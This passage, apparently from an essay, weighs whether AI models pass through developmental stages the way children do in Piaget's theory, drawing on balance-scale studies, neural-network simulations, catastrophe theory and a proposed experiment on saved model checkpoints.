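In a 2001 study, Brenda Jansen and van der Maas applied these tests to the balance scale. They focused on the shift from Rule I to Rule II, when children first take distance into account. On problems with equal weights and unequal distances, children tended to get nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong, as the model predicts. To look for hysteresis, the researchers gave children a series of problems in which the difference in distance grew step by step and then shrank again. Some children did not use distance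 until the difference was large, but then kept using it when the difference was small. A child whose attention to distance simply grew with the size of the difference would have switched at the same point in both directions.

This is some of the strongest evidence for a real break in a child's thinking, but it concerns one step on one task, and only some of the children showed the lag. Two clusters of scores alone are weaker evidence, because they could also come from a test with many nearly identical questions, where a child who can answer one can answer them all.

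In the late 1980s James McClelland trained a small neural network on balance-scale problems by making many slight adjustments to its connections. Its answers stayed much the same for long periods and then changed quickly, and it moved through behaviour resembling Rules I, II and III. So a system that learns gradually can behave as if it had stages. But it can also progress much as children do while learning very different methods. In 2007 Philip Quinlan, van der Maas and colleagues found that related networks followed some of the rules that children use, along with others that researchers had never seen in children. The networks also did not seem to master the correct rule.

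Neither the jumps nor the gradual learning is enough to show whether the stages are real. In catastrophe theory, gradual causes can produce sudden changes, so a smooth fall in a model's prediction error could accompany a real break in what it can do. A benchmark that averages many tasks could also hide sudden changes on each of them. If ten children each jump from 0 to 10 points in a different month, for example, their average rises by a steady one point a month.

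### Why models do not grow up

Unlike a theory of AI stages, Piaget's theory could draw on causes of development that all children share. Children everywhere have similar brains that mature on a similar schedule, and they live in a world where objects fall and water keeps its volume. It is therefore plausible that they would acquire some abilities in the same order, even if culture and schooling change the age at which they do so.

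AI developers can alter almost all of these causes. One company may train a model heavily on mathematics and add images later, while another does the opposite. Both can change a model's design, training data or tools between releases. If their models still develop in the same order, the cause may be that some tasks contain others, that the companies train on similar text, or that they copy each other's priorities. If the order depends on similar text and shared priorities, a company could change it by deciding to train differently, whereas a parent cannot make a child understand algebra before she recognises faces.

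Successive models are separate systems. A psychologist who follows a girl from age 4 to 12 sees one person change, but GPT-4 did not turn into Astra. Comparing them is more like comparing two children from different schools, where the older one also had better teachers and a calculator. A difference between those children can't show how either of them developed. When "the model reached the next stage" is true of a company's products, it describes improvement from one product to the next.

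The comparison with childhood works best within a single training run, where saved versions of one model record a continuous history. Within such runs, Liu and colleagues found a broadly shared order of simple skills, and Du and colleagues found that several abilities began to improve at about the same prediction error. But the order reflects the training that the developers chose, and after the run they can make thousands of identical copies of the model and train each differently.

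AI researchers could run a test that no psychologist could carry out on children. They could take copies of one saved model, teach half the supposedly higher ability and the rest the supposedly lower one, and see which group learned the other ability more quickly. If the copies could master the higher ability without acquiring the lower, the levels would have no necessary order. But if every attempt failed until the lower ability was in place, even with different data and training methods, the order would have a basis in how such systems learn.
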